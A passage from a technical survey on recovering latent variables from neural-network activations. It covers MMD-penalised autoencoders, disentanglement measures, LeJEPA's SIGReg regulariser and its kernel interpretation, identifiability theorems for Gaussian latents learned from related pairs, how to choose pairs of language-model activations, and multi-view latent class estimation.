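where $D$ is any divergence that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With $\alpha=0$, $\lambda=1$ and the KL divergence for $D$, this is the standard variational autoencoder. With $\alpha=1$, the per-input penalty disappears. The version that uses the MMD for $D$ is the *MMD-VAE*. They recommend $\alpha=0$ for simple decoders and $\alpha=1$ for complex ones.

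They tested the complex case on MNIST digits with a decoder that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, so it can model digits without any code. They then trained a classifier to read the digit from the code, using 1,000 labelled examples. With the standard variational autoencoder, the classifier did no better than random guessing. That model had the lowest MMD to the prior of any they tried, but only because its codes were close to random draws from the prior. An autoencoder with no penalty gave the best classification when there were few codes, and the MMD-VAE caught up as the number of codes grew. *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026) also addresses unused codes, replacing the fixed prior with one that emerges from an ensemble of encoders.

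The per-input penalty can also be too weak. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a dataset of two points, −1 and 1. If the codes for the two points move apart and their variances shrink, the decoder can distinguish the points with near certainty and concentrate its density on the right one. The reconstruction term then improves without limit, faster than the penalty grows, and the codes diverge to plus and minus infinity. An MMD penalty with a large weight ($\lambda=500$) kept the codes near the prior.

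The imbalance is worse when $x$ has many more coordinates than $z$, as it does when $x$ is an activation vector. The KL divergence between two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ coordinates is $n\varepsilon^2/2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 20 nats over 4,000 activation coordinates but only 0.05 nats over ten codes, so a model that cannot fit both will fit the activations at the expense of the codes.

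Tolstikhin and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method from optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions by the least average cost of moving one onto the other. They restate a theorem showing that, when the decoder is deterministic, this cost between the data and model distributions equals the smallest reconstruction error of any encoder whose aggregate posterior equals the prior. Their *Wasserstein autoencoder* replaces this constraint with a penalty on the difference between the aggregate posterior and the prior. One version uses a discriminator for the penalty, like the adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues, and the other uses the MMD.

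"Wasserstein Auto-Encoders" tests image generation on CelebA, a set of about 203,000 photographs of faces. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower for more realistic images, was 63 for a variational autoencoder, 55 for the MMD version and 42 for the discriminator version. The discriminator version was less stable in training.

They also found that a Gaussian kernel did not pull codes far from the prior back toward it. They replaced it with the inverse multiquadratic kernel, $C/(C+\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, setting $C$ to the expected squared distance between two draws from the prior. For an eight-dimensional standard normal prior, $C$ is 16. At a distance of 20, the slope of this kernel is about 0.004 in magnitude, while that of the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/16)$ is about $3\times10^{-11}$. An encoder that begins training with badly scaled codes would therefore learn almost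 nothing from the Gaussian kernel.

### Measuring the independence of the codes

Fruytier, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Latent Spaces With MMD*, applied this loss to disentanglement. They summed three Gaussian kernels with length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the median distance between points in the batch, and used the all-pairs estimate of the squared MMD. They used a batch size of 512 and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.3, though weights from 0.1 to 2 gave comparable results.

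The experiments used seven image datasets, with five random seeds each. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet contain real images. The other four contain simple synthetic shapes with known factors. dSprites varies shape, size, rotation and position, while XY varies only position, XYC adds colour intensity, and XYCS also adds shape. The baselines were a plain autoencoder, a standard variational autoencoder, three variants of it designed for disentanglement ($\beta$-VAE, $\beta$-TCVAE and FactorVAE), and DGAE, an autoencoder with an orthogonality constraint.

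Fruytier and colleagues introduced the *Latent Predictability Score* to measure the codes' independence without labels. They encode a large sample, train a regression model to predict each code from all the others, and compute $R^2$, the share of variance explained, on held-out data. The score is the average $R^2$ over the codes, and 0 is best. It can be slightly negative when a regression does worse on held-out data than predicting the mean. The table gives the score computed with boosted decision trees, followed by the reconstruction error as a share of the signal's size.

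| Dataset (number of codes) | MMD penalty | Standard variational autoencoder | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (64) | 0.03; 0.068 | 0.47; 0.087 | 0.46; 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10 (64) | 0.04; 0.027 | 0.63; 0.056 | 0.51; 0.026 |
| MNIST (12) | 0.22; 0.064 | 0.25; 0.137 | 0.54; 0.062 |
| dSprites (5) | 0.04; 0.016 | 0.10; 0.034 | 0.19; 0.013 |

The MMD penalty slightly worsened reconstruction but made the codes much harder to predict from one another. This advantage was largest with 64 codes. On CIFAR-10, the predictability score stayed low as the number of codes grew, while it rose for most of the baselines.

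The comparison with variational autoencoders is uneven because Fruytier and colleagues score those models on the means of the encoder's distributions, whereas the per-input penalty acts on the whole distributions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the means tended to become more correlated under stronger regularisation, and that this tendency was strong in two of the baselines, $\beta$-VAE and $\beta$-TCVAE. With a deterministic encoder, the MMD penalty acts on the same values that are scored.

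The score also depends on the regression model. On MNIST, replacing the decision trees with a small neural network reversed the order of the two methods, giving 0.33 for the MMD penalty and 0.24 for the standard variational autoencoder. Even a score of 0 would not prove independence. Let $z_1$ be standard normal and let $z_2$ be $z_1$ multiplied by a random sign. Both codes are then standard normal, and the best prediction of either from the other is 0. The score is therefore 0, even though the codes always have the same absolute value.

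They show what the kernel adds by replacing the MMD with a KL penalty on the mean and covariance of each batch of codes. This penalty also targets the aggregate posterior but constrains only its first two moments. On MNIST, the resulting codes were uncorrelated (their covariance matrix was diagonal), but each was almost fully predictable from the rest (the Latent Predictability Score was 0.97).

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data depend on a single angle $\theta$, spread evenly around the circle, and the encoder outputs four codes:

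$$\sqrt2\cos\theta,\quad \sqrt2\sin\theta,\quad \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\quad \sqrt2\sin2\theta .$$

Each of the four codes has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated, so a penalty on their mean and covariance is zero. But each code can be computed from the other three. For example, $\cos\theta=\sin2\theta/(2\sin\theta)$. A characteristic kernel gives a positive MMD because the codes lie on a closed curve, unlike four independent normal variables.

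### Independent codes with the wrong meaning

These results concern the independence of codes learned from images, not from a network's activations. Fruytier and colleagues' tests against known factors also show that independence is a poor guide to recovery. With a Gaussian prior on dSprites, the Latent Predictability Score was 0.04, but a standard disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1 was only 0.025. A regression on all five codes together still predicted the factors well (0.95 on the matching measure of informativeness), so the encoder had kept the information but mixed it across the codes.

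Fruytier and colleagues found something similar in their copying experiment, which used a prior with no known formula. They trained a plain autoencoder on MNIST, saved its codes, and used them as the prior for a second autoencoder. The second network's codes had nearly the same covariance matrix and individual histograms as the first's. They then varied one code at a time in both networks and compared the decoded images. Where a code in the first network changed the slant of a digit, for instance, the corresponding code in the second changed something else. They conclude that matching the aggregate posterior is not enough to reproduce a representation. Similar covariances and histograms do not establish that the full joint distributions matched. For example, if one code is standard normal and another is the same code multiplied by a random sign, the pair has the same covariances and histograms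 as two independent standard normal codes. But the theory predicts the same outcome even when the joint distributions match exactly.

*On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin, 2018) had reported a more encouraging result on dSprites. Its best MMD autoencoder scored 98.8% on a test of whether the codes reveal which of five factors two images share, against 85.4% for the best $\beta$-VAE. Following an earlier protocol, Rubenstein and colleagues discarded the lower half of the scores at each setting, then used the true factors to pick the best models. A researcher working with activations can't select models this way, because the true factors are unknown. Locatello and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the random seed, so a typical run may fall well short of 98.8%.

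### Choosing the prior

The usual prior is a standard normal, which is unchanged by rotation and so cannot favour one set of axes over another. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) found that priors without this symmetry can improve disentanglement. The MMD can be computed from samples alone, so such a prior is easy to try. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest a circular latent variable for rotation angle, since 0° and 360° are the same, together with a discrete variable for shape.

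Fruytier and colleagues raised the disentanglement measure on XY from 0.20 to 0.47 by replacing a Gaussian prior with a uniform one, which matches the uniform distribution of the true positions. The standard deviation over five seeds was about 0.24 with each prior, so this result is only suggestive. On dSprites, they used a uniform prior for one code, a Gaussian for another and a mixture of two Gaussians for each of the other three. This raised the measure from 0.025 to 0.196, well beyond the variation between seeds, but only to about the level of a standard variational autoencoder (0.225). The codes also became somewhat more dependent on one another.

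A code whose histogram still has the wrong shape after training is a sign of trouble. In the dSprites experiment, a code with a uniform prior came out Gaussian, with the right mean and variance. Fruytier and colleagues suspect the cause is the Gaussian kernel, which matches low-order moments better than sharp edges.

A more serious mistake, requiring independent codes for correlated variables, may go unnoticed. If formality and hostility are correlated in the data, a flexible encoder can still produce two independent codes, and both the histograms and the reconstruction error may look fine. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) instead models each variable as a function of others plus noise, and applies the MMD penalty to the noise terms. This replaces the assumption that the variables are independent with the assumption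 that the noise terms are.

The penalty can also encourage the codes to be independent of a known variable. *Generative Priors Conditioned on Natural Language for Bayesian Inversion in PDEs* (2026) pairs each code with an embedding of a text description of the same data, and compares these pairs to pairs in which the code comes from the prior and the embedding from a random example. A small MMD means that the codes are nearly independent of the text and close to the prior. One could use the same method with activations to find variation that a known label does not explain.

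### Choosing the number of codes

A deterministic encoder with too many codes has to fill a space of higher dimension than the data. Rubenstein and colleagues showed this with images of a grey square that varied only in brightness. With two codes and a uniform prior on a box, the encoder curled the one-dimensional data to cover as much of the box as it could. Larger batches produced tighter curls. This curling makes the codes harder to interpret, because each code rises and falls repeatedly as the square gets steadily brighter.

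Reconstruction error can keep falling even when an autoencoder has too many codes. On CelebA, it fell steadily as the number of codes rose from 32 to 256. The Fréchet Inception Distance of generated images improved from 75.0 with 32 codes to 71.6 with 64, but worsened to 147.6 with 256. With 256 codes, most of the latent space consisted of holes, which are regions the decoder was not trained on. One sign of too many codes is therefore that draws from the prior decode badly while real inputs reconstruct well.

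An encoder that outputs a distribution rather than a single point can fill a spare dimension with noise. In the grey-square experiment, it did this by mapping each image to a tall, thin box. On CelebA, however, the variances shrank almost to zero in most dimensions, making the encoder nearly deterministic. Rubenstein and colleagues countered this by penalising the absolute value of each log-variance, which favours a variance of exactly 1. If a dimension always has variance 1 and its pooled distribution matches a standard normal prior, its mean must be 0 for every input, so it carries no information. Counting the dimensions that do carry information gives a rough estimate of how many variables the data need. With this penalty suitably tuned, an encoder with 256 dimensions gave images about as good as those from the best deterministic encoder, with lower reconstruction error.

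If there are too few codes, the reconstruction error is high and drops sharply when more are added. With too few, the encoder keeps whatever reduces squared error most, so it may drop a property that shifts hundreds of activation coordinates slightly and keep an uninteresting one that shifts a few coordinates a lot.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Published weights for the MMD penalty vary widely. Tolstikhin and colleagues used 10 for MNIST and 100 for CelebA, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000, and Fruytier and colleagues used 0.3. These weights do not transfer between implementations because the reconstruction error depends on the scale of the data and on whether the implementation sums or averages over coordinates, while the squared MMD is at most 2 for a kernel with values between 0 and 1. With 4,000 coordinates, summing requires a weight 4,000 times larger than averaging does.

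The suitable penalty weight also depends on the kernel. The sample program in Ermon Group's *A Tutorial on Information Maximizing Variational Autoencoders (InfoVAE)* divides the squared distance by the number of codes $d$ twice, which makes the length scale $d/\sqrt2$. With 64 codes, two typical draws from a standard normal prior then have a similarity of 0.97, so the MMD stays small even between quite different distributions. A weight that suits this kernel could be far too large for a kernel with a shorter length scale.

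Zhao and colleagues set the weight on the MMD penalty so that the two terms of the loss are about equal in size. This is a reasonable starting point for activations rescaled to a common variance. If the weight is too large, the reconstruction error rises well above that of a plain autoencoder with the same number of codes. If it is too small, the codes no longer match the prior, and their MMD to it exceeds the MMD between two independent samples from the prior. This comparison should use many held-out inputs, because in the grey-square experiment the curl was obvious in a plot of 1,000 codes but hard to see in a plot of 100.

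## Training on related pairs with a Gaussian target

An autoencoder treats each activation separately, so its codes can match the prior and still mix the variables the researcher wants. Pairs of related activations add information. Two activations from neighbouring moments of one process, for example, should have similar underlying variables, and an encoder that mixes those variables will usually make the two codes less similar than they could be.

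Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, train an encoder on pairs without any decoder. Their method is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a type of network that learns by predicting the code of one input from the code of a related input. For a pair $x,x'$ and an encoder $f$, the loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg},$$

averaged over a batch. The first term pulls the two codes together. On its own it would be useless, because an encoder that gives every input the same code brings it to zero. This failure is known as *collapse*. The second term, Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, prevents collapse by pushing the pooled codes toward a standard normal distribution, which has variance 1 in every direction.

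In their experiments, the related inputs are crops of one photograph, and they suggest starting with $\lambda=0.05$. They chose a Gaussian because they prove that, for a fixed total variance, it minimises a measure of the bias of simple predictors trained on the codes when the prediction task isn't known in advance. This reason is unrelated to hidden variables.

### How SIGReg compares the codes with a Gaussian

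SIGReg reduces a comparison in many dimensions to many comparisons in one dimension:

1. Draw random directions, which are unit vectors $a$ in the space of codes. Balestriero and LeCun suggest 1,024 of them, drawn afresh at every training step.
2. Project the codes $z_1,\dots,z_n$ onto each direction, which gives $n$ numbers $u_j=a^\top z_j$.
3. Compute the *empirical characteristic function* of these numbers, $\hat\varphi(t)=\frac1n\sum_j e^{itu_j}$, at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5. This is the Fourier transform of the sample.
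4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard normal variable, using the *Epps–Pulley statistic*:

$$n\int\left|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2e^{-t^2/2}\,dt .$$

5. Average the statistic over the directions.

A batch of two one-dimensional codes, {−1, 1}, has the characteristic function $\cos t$. At $t=1$ this equals 0.54, close to the standard normal's value of 0.61, but at $t=2$ it equals −0.42, while the standard normal's value is 0.14. The integral is 0.109. If both codes had collapsed to 0, the characteristic function would be 1 everywhere and the integral would be 0.409.

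Two distributions are equal if all their one-dimensional projections are equal (the Cramér–Wold theorem), so one-dimensional comparisons are enough in principle. However, a few fixed directions could miss a problem. For example, if one code is standard normal and another is the same code with a random sign, the points form an X. They are normally distributed along either axis, but half of them project to exactly 0 along a diagonal. Balestriero and LeCun placed such an X in two dimensions of a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian sample, and SIGReg detected and corrected it with 10 new directions per step. They also report that 16 new directions per step can outperform thousands of fixed ones.

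Comparing only a few moments along each direction would take less compute, but matching any finite number of moments provably doesn't guarantee that the distributions match. If the test compares only means and variances along many directions, the method becomes equivalent to an earlier one called VICReg, which *whitens* the codes by giving them mean 0 and variance 1 and removing correlations between them.

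### SIGReg as a maximum mean discrepancy

The Epps–Pulley integral is $\sqrt{2\pi}$ times the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, because that kernel gives the weight $e^{-t^2/2}$ in the Fourier form of the squared MMD. For the codes {−1, 1}, the integral is about 0.109, so the squared MMD is 0.109/$\sqrt{2\pi}$ ≈ 0.044. Computing the squared MMD directly from average kernel values gives the same result. The averages are 0.5677 within the codes, 0.5774 within the normal distribution and 0.5507 between the two, and 0.5677 + 0.5774 − 2 × 0.5507 ≈ 0.044.

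Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *KERJEPA*, prove the corresponding result for codes with any number of dimensions $d$. Averaged over all directions, SIGReg is the squared MMD between the codes and the Gaussian target under the kernel

$$\kappa_d(x,y)={}_1F_1\!\left(\tfrac12;\tfrac d2;-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right),$$

where ${}_1F_1$ is Kummer's confluent hypergeometric function and $\gamma=1/(2\ell^2)$ for a length scale $\ell$ on each projection. The reason is short. The squared MMD is linear in the kernel, so averaging it over directions is the same as averaging the kernel. The average of $\exp(-\gamma(a^\top(x-y))^2)$ over all unit vectors $a$ is $\kappa_d$.

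This kernel has much heavier tails than a Gaussian one. In two dimensions with $\ell=1$, two codes at a distance of 10 have a similarity of about 0.08, compared with $2\times10^{-22}$ under the ordinary Gaussian kernel. The similarity is higher because the codes, though far apart along most directions, are close along directions nearly perpendicular to the line between them. SIGReg can therefore pull back distant codes that a Gaussian kernel would barely affect. The shape of $\kappa_d$ also changes with $d$, which matters when choosing a kernel in high dimensions.

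Writing SIGReg as an MMD lets one compute it without random directions. This removes the noise from sampling directions, but the computation grows with the square of the batch size instead of linearly. Zimmermann and colleagues compared such variants on Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs. They varied the kernel, tried Gaussian and Laplace targets, and tested a related distance, the *kernel Stein discrepancy*, which uses the gradient of the target's log-density. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features scored between 90.25% and 91.90% in every case. Using too few random directions slowed training, especially when the code had many dimensions.

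On the full ImageNet, the MMD version reached 77.9%, 80.8% and 81.5% with small, medium and large networks. iBOT, an established method trained on the same images, reached 77.1%, 79.4% and 80.9%. The regulariser may not be the only cause of the improvement, because training also used a slowly updated teacher network and standardised targets, and runs without the standardisation collapsed. The narrow range on Imagenette suggests that the exact kernel matters little for classification, but it does not show whether any of these encoders recovered the variables behind the images.

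### Why pairs can identify Gaussian variables

Klindt and colleagues ask when a LeJEPA encoder does recover the variables. They suppose that latent variables $z=(z_1,\dots,z_N)$ produce the observation $x=g(z)$ through an unknown nonlinear function $g$, and that a related pair comes from two latent vectors, $z$ and $z'$. They make three general assumptions:

- the latent variables are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the others;
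- $z$ and $z'$ have the same distribution;
- each $z_i'$ is a function of $z_i$ plus noise that does not depend on $z_i$.

Their main theorem adds that the variables are standard normal and that all of them change at the same rate:

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad 0<\rho<1 .$$

The number $\rho$ is the correlation between the two values of a latent variable in a pair. Let $h(z)$ be the code that the encoder outputs when the true variables are $z$, with as many codes as latent variables. If the codes are distributed as $\mathcal N(0,I)$, then

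$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2\;\ge\;2(1-\rho)N,$$

and equality holds only if $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is linear identifiability. The encoder can be any function, however irregular, although it can only reach the minimum if $g$ loses no information about $z$.

The proof rests on how fast different functions of $z$ lose their correlation across a pair. For codes with variance 1, minimising the distance between $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ is the same as maximising their correlation. Any such code is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, written in *Hermite polynomials*, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. The first three in one variable are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. For the quadratic one, substituting the formula for $z'$ and averaging over the noise gives

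$$\mathbb E[z'^2-1\mid z]=\rho^2z^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(z^2-1).$$

The quadratic part has a correlation of only $\rho^2$ across the pair. In general, a part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$, and parts of different degrees are uncorrelated across the pair. If $w_d$ is the share of a code's variance at degree $d$, the code's correlation across pairs is $w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots$. Because the shares sum to 1, this correlation can equal $\rho$ only if the code is entirely linear.

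With $\rho=0.9$, several possible codes compare as follows. Each has variance 1, and the loss is its contribution to the squared distance.

| Code | Degrees | Correlation across pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $z_1^3/\sqrt{15}$ | 60% degree 1, 40% degree 3 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
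| first coordinate of $z$ turned by $\pi\lVert z\rVert$ | 1% degree 1, the rest degree 3 or higher | at most 0.73 | at least 0.54 |

The last row is the norm-dependent rotation, which neither prior matching nor reconstruction could rule out. The pair loss rules it out because two nearby points at slightly different distances from the origin turn by different angles and end up further apart. The pair loss cannot distinguish between the first two rows, so the theorem identifies the latent variables only up to a rotation.

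The last step of the proof combines the codes. Each code is a linear function of $z$ with variance 1, and the codes are uncorrelated, so together they form a rotation of $z$. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but took some standard lemmas as given.

### Non-Gaussian variables and imperfect training

The theorem has a converse. Under the three general assumptions, if every whitened encoder that minimises the pair loss is linear in $z$, then $z$ must be Gaussian. The encoder learns the function of a latent variable that is most predictable across pairs. For that function to be a straight line, the slope of the variable's log-density must also be a straight line, which is true only of a Gaussian.

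When a variable is not Gaussian, its most predictable function is still monotonic, so it preserves the order of the values but distorts their scale. Klindt and colleagues suggest that if all the variables share one non-Gaussian distribution and change in the same way, the encoder would recover a rotation of these distorted variables, though they leave a rigorous treatment to later work. An exactly Gaussian target cannot remove the distortion, because a rotation of non-Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, and an encoder that matches the target must therefore transform the variables nonlinearly.

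A Gaussian target can also have the wrong geometry, for example when a latent variable is an angle. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to variables on curved surfaces such as spheres, and concludes that the target distribution should match the variables' geometry.

No real encoder reaches the minimum exactly, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect one. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the pair loss exceeds its minimum, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the covariance of the codes is from the identity matrix. With $D=\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$, some rotation $Q$ satisfies

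$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2 .$$

Suppose there are ten latent variables, $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Then $D$ is 0.11 and the bound is 0.14, or 1.4% of the total variance of 10. If $\rho$ is 0.99, the same $\delta$ gives a bound of 2.1, or 21%. The minimum loss is 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so an excess of 0.02 is 1% of the minimum in the first and 10% in the second. Nobody knows $\rho$ for activations, so a researcher cannot compute $\delta$ or use the bound to certify a trained encoder.

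### Experiments with known latent variables

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theory on two-dimensional Gaussian variables scrambled in four ways, including the norm-dependent rotation. The encoder undid each scrambling up to a rotation, but its success depended on the weight $\lambda$. With $\rho=0.9$, a linear readout of the codes explained at least 98% of the variance of the true variables ($R^2\ge0.98$) for $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.05. $R^2$ fell to 0.05 at $\lambda=0.0001$, where the regulariser was too weak for recovery, and to 0.002 at $\lambda=0.5$, where the encoder produced Gaussian codes that carried almost no information about $z$.

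They then increased the number of latent variables. In their latest results, $R^2$ was above 0.999 for every size up to 2,048 variables with both SIGReg and VICReg. At 4,096 variables, both fell to about 0.65 with batches of 256, but SIGReg returned to 0.999 with batches of 1,024. A third objective, InfoNCE, did worse in high dimensions because its kernel had a fixed width. These tests were favourable because the encoder's architecture matched the inverse of the scrambling function and a linear readout of the raw observations already gave an $R^2$ of 0.73 to 0.78.

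To test the converse, they varied the shape of the latent distribution from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform. All three objectives recovered the latent variables best when the distribution was Gaussian. With heavy tails, SIGReg and InfoNCE degraded less than VICReg.

The most informative test for real applications used 64 × 64 images of a simulated robot arm, with its two joint angles as the latent variables. When the researchers drew Gaussian angles and built pairs by the formula, $R^2$ reached 0.95. When they instead took pairs from recordings of the arm as a trained controller moved it, a linear map from the angles to the codes never achieved an $R^2$ above 0.5. At the best spacing, eight frames apart, a map from the codes to the angles achieved $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two angles. So the codes held much of the information about the angles, along with nonlinear distortions.

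Pairing adjacent frames was among the worst choices. The arm had barely moved between them, and a linear readout of the codes recovered nothing about the second joint. The recordings violated several assumptions (the angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different rates, and angles wrapped around), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one violation. Klindt and colleagues also used the true angles to choose the best $\lambda$ for each condition.

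### Setting the number of codes

The theorem assumes that the number of codes equals the number of latent variables. When Klindt and colleagues trained encoders with fewer than eight codes on eight latent variables, the encoders preserved some directions of the latent space and lost the others. Using more than eight codes did not improve recovery.

They found a way to read off the right number without labels. The *participation ratio* of the codes is

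$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ here are the eigenvalues of the codes' covariance matrix. It equals the number of codes when all directions have the same variance. In their tests it did so up to the true number of latent variables and then fell behind. A researcher could therefore train encoders of increasing size and stop where the ratio drops below the number of codes. This works only if the regulariser cannot force the spare dimensions to look Gaussian as well. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that when the codes greatly outnumber the latent variables, an isotropic target does not determine which part of the code space holds them.

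### The role of the pairs

The related pairs contribute most to identifying the latent variables. The proof uses the Gaussian distribution of the *latent variables* throughout, but it requires the codes only to be whitened, which is why VICReg performed as well as SIGReg on Gaussian latents. The norm-dependent rotation is the clearest example. Its outputs are already Gaussian, so SIGReg would not change an encoder that copied them, and only the training on pairs would.

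The MMD plays a modest role here. It keeps the codes from collapsing, which a penalty on their covariance does equally well under ideal conditions. Matching the full distribution may still help when those conditions don't hold, as it did with heavy-tailed variables.

### Recovery up to a rotation

A rotation preserves distances and angles between latent vectors, and a linear probe can recover any of the original variables from the rotated codes. But each code may still mix several of those variables, as in the 45° rotation of formality and hostility.

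Every direction here is Gaussian, which makes the nonlinear problem solvable but also prevents linear ICA from undoing the rotation.

The variables can be recovered individually if they change at different rates. Suppose formality has a correlation of 0.95 across pairs and hostility 0.92. The covariance between the two codes of a pair is then $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(0.95,\,0.92)\,Q^\top$. Its eigenvectors are the columns of $Q$, so computing them recovers each variable up to sign and order. The rates must differ enough to estimate from the data, but the fastest variable can change at most about twice as fast as the slowest. This means the smallest correlation must exceed the square of the largest, as it does here, since 0.95² is about 0.90. *Slow feature analysis*, an older method, can handle larger differences by extracting the variables one at a time, but Klindt and colleagues describe the procedure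 as fragile beyond a handful of variables.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, use the observations instead. Each latent variable affects a set of observed coordinates, called its *footprint*. If $z_1$ affects only $x_1$ and $z_2$ affects only $x_2$, there are two dependencies. After a 45° rotation, each rotated variable affects both coordinates, so there are four dependencies. They prove that choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every variable up to sign and order, provided that no two variables have the same footprint and that effects do not cancel out. One can apply the method to a trained encoder.

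Activations may well violate the footprint condition. If formality and hostility each shift every coordinate of the activation slightly, they have the same footprint, and counting dependencies cannot separate them.

### Choosing pairs of activations

To apply this to a language model, a researcher must choose which activations to pair. The choice largely determines what the encoder can recover, because the pair loss rewards the encoder for capturing whatever the two activations share.

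Adjacent tokens are the easiest pairs to collect, since a single document contains thousands. Their main weakness is that properties of text change at very different rates. Suppose the topic, represented by a variable $z$, has a correlation of 0.98 from one token to the next, while a grammatical property has 0.5. The square of $z$ then has a correlation of about 0.96, and all Hermite polynomials of $z$ up to degree 34 have correlations above 0.5. A whitened encoder with two codes would output $z$ and $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and leave out the grammatical property. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in their tests. An exactly Gaussian target would rule out this pair of codes, because $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ never falls below −0.71, but their theorem does not establish what the encoder would learn instead.

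Adjacent tokens also fit the other assumptions poorly. Activations at the start of a document may follow a different distribution from later ones. Many properties of text change abruptly rather than gradually, as when a quotation opens or the language changes from English to French. An on–off variable is not Gaussian, and the noise in its changes depends on its current value.

Some neighbouring tokens may share too little information. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) constructs codes that approach SIGReg's isotropic target even though the codes of a context and its continuation share almost no information. SIGReg constrains only the pooled distribution, so it cannot detect this. In the Gaussian theory, weakly related pairs have a small $\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$, a linear code has a loss of 1.80 and a quadratic one 1.98, a difference that training noise could easily hide. Tokens further apart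 might balance the rates better, as frames eight apart did for the robot arm, so it makes sense to compare several distances.

Paraphrases suit a researcher who wants variables such as topic or hostility, because they change the wording of a text but keep its meaning. A paraphrase may also change how formal the text is. If it does so at random, formality will have a correlation near 0 across pairs and the encoder will not learn it. The two texts in a pair must also come from the same distribution. A researcher can meet this requirement by pairing two rewrites of the same sentence, made in the same way, but not by pairing a human sentence with a machine rewrite.

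Correlated variables are less of a problem here than they were for the autoencoder. If formality and hostility are jointly Gaussian and change at the same rate, then even when they are correlated, some linear combinations of them are independent and satisfy the theorem. The encoder then recovers the two variables up to a general linear map, so a linear probe can still read each of them.

Paraphrases rarely have the same number of tokens, so the researcher must choose one activation per text, such as the one at the last token or an average over all tokens. Klindt and colleagues argue that variables that add up many small effects tend to be Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. An average over a long passage is more likely to be such a variable than the activation at a single token, which is an advantage when the target is Gaussian. However, averaging hides anything that changes within the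 passage.

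## Using several views or interventions

Researchers can use pairs of related activations to identify Gaussian variables that drift gradually, but the theory does not cover on–off properties, such as whether a passage is in French. They can still identify such properties from interventions, or from several *views* that share nothing except the latent variables.

### Hidden classes and three views

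Suppose every document belongs to one of two hidden classes, and three detectors each read a different passage of it and answer yes or no. Given the class, their answers are independent. Here are two models of such data:

| | Documents in class A | Chance of "yes" in class A | Chance of "yes" in class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Under both models, each detector outputs yes for half of the documents, and any two detectors both output yes for 29% of them. Data from only two detectors therefore cannot distinguish the models, however many documents are tested. With a third detector, all three output yes for 18.5% of documents under Model 1 and 17.3% under Model 2.

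Song, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Multi-View Latent Variable Models*, extend this idea to views of any kind. Their latent variable takes one of $k$ values, and the value $h$ has probability $\pi_h$. They embed the joint distribution of several views by averaging the outer product ($\otimes$) of the views' feature vectors. If all views have the same distribution given $z$, the embeddings for two and three views are

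$$C_{12}=\sum_h\pi_h\,\mu_h\otimes\mu_h,\qquad C_{123}=\sum_h\pi_h\,\mu_h\otimes\mu_h\otimes\mu_h,$$

where $\mu_h$ is the kernel mean embedding of one view given $z=h$. They also show how to reduce the case of differently distributed views to this one.

The two-view embedding equals $AA^\top$, where the columns of $A$ are $\sqrt{\pi_h}\,\mu_h$. Replacing $A$ with $AQ$ for any rotation $Q$ leaves it unchanged, which is the same ambiguity that troubles factor analysis. The third view removes it, in four steps:

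1. Find the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the two-view embedding.
2. Use them to whiten the three-view embedding, which becomes a $k\times k\times k$ array. The vectors that represent the classes are now perpendicular.
3. Find these vectors by applying the array to a starting vector over and over until its direction settles. Such an array splits into perpendicular components in only one way, so no free rotation is left.
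4. Undo the whitening to get each $\mu_h$ and $\pi_h$.

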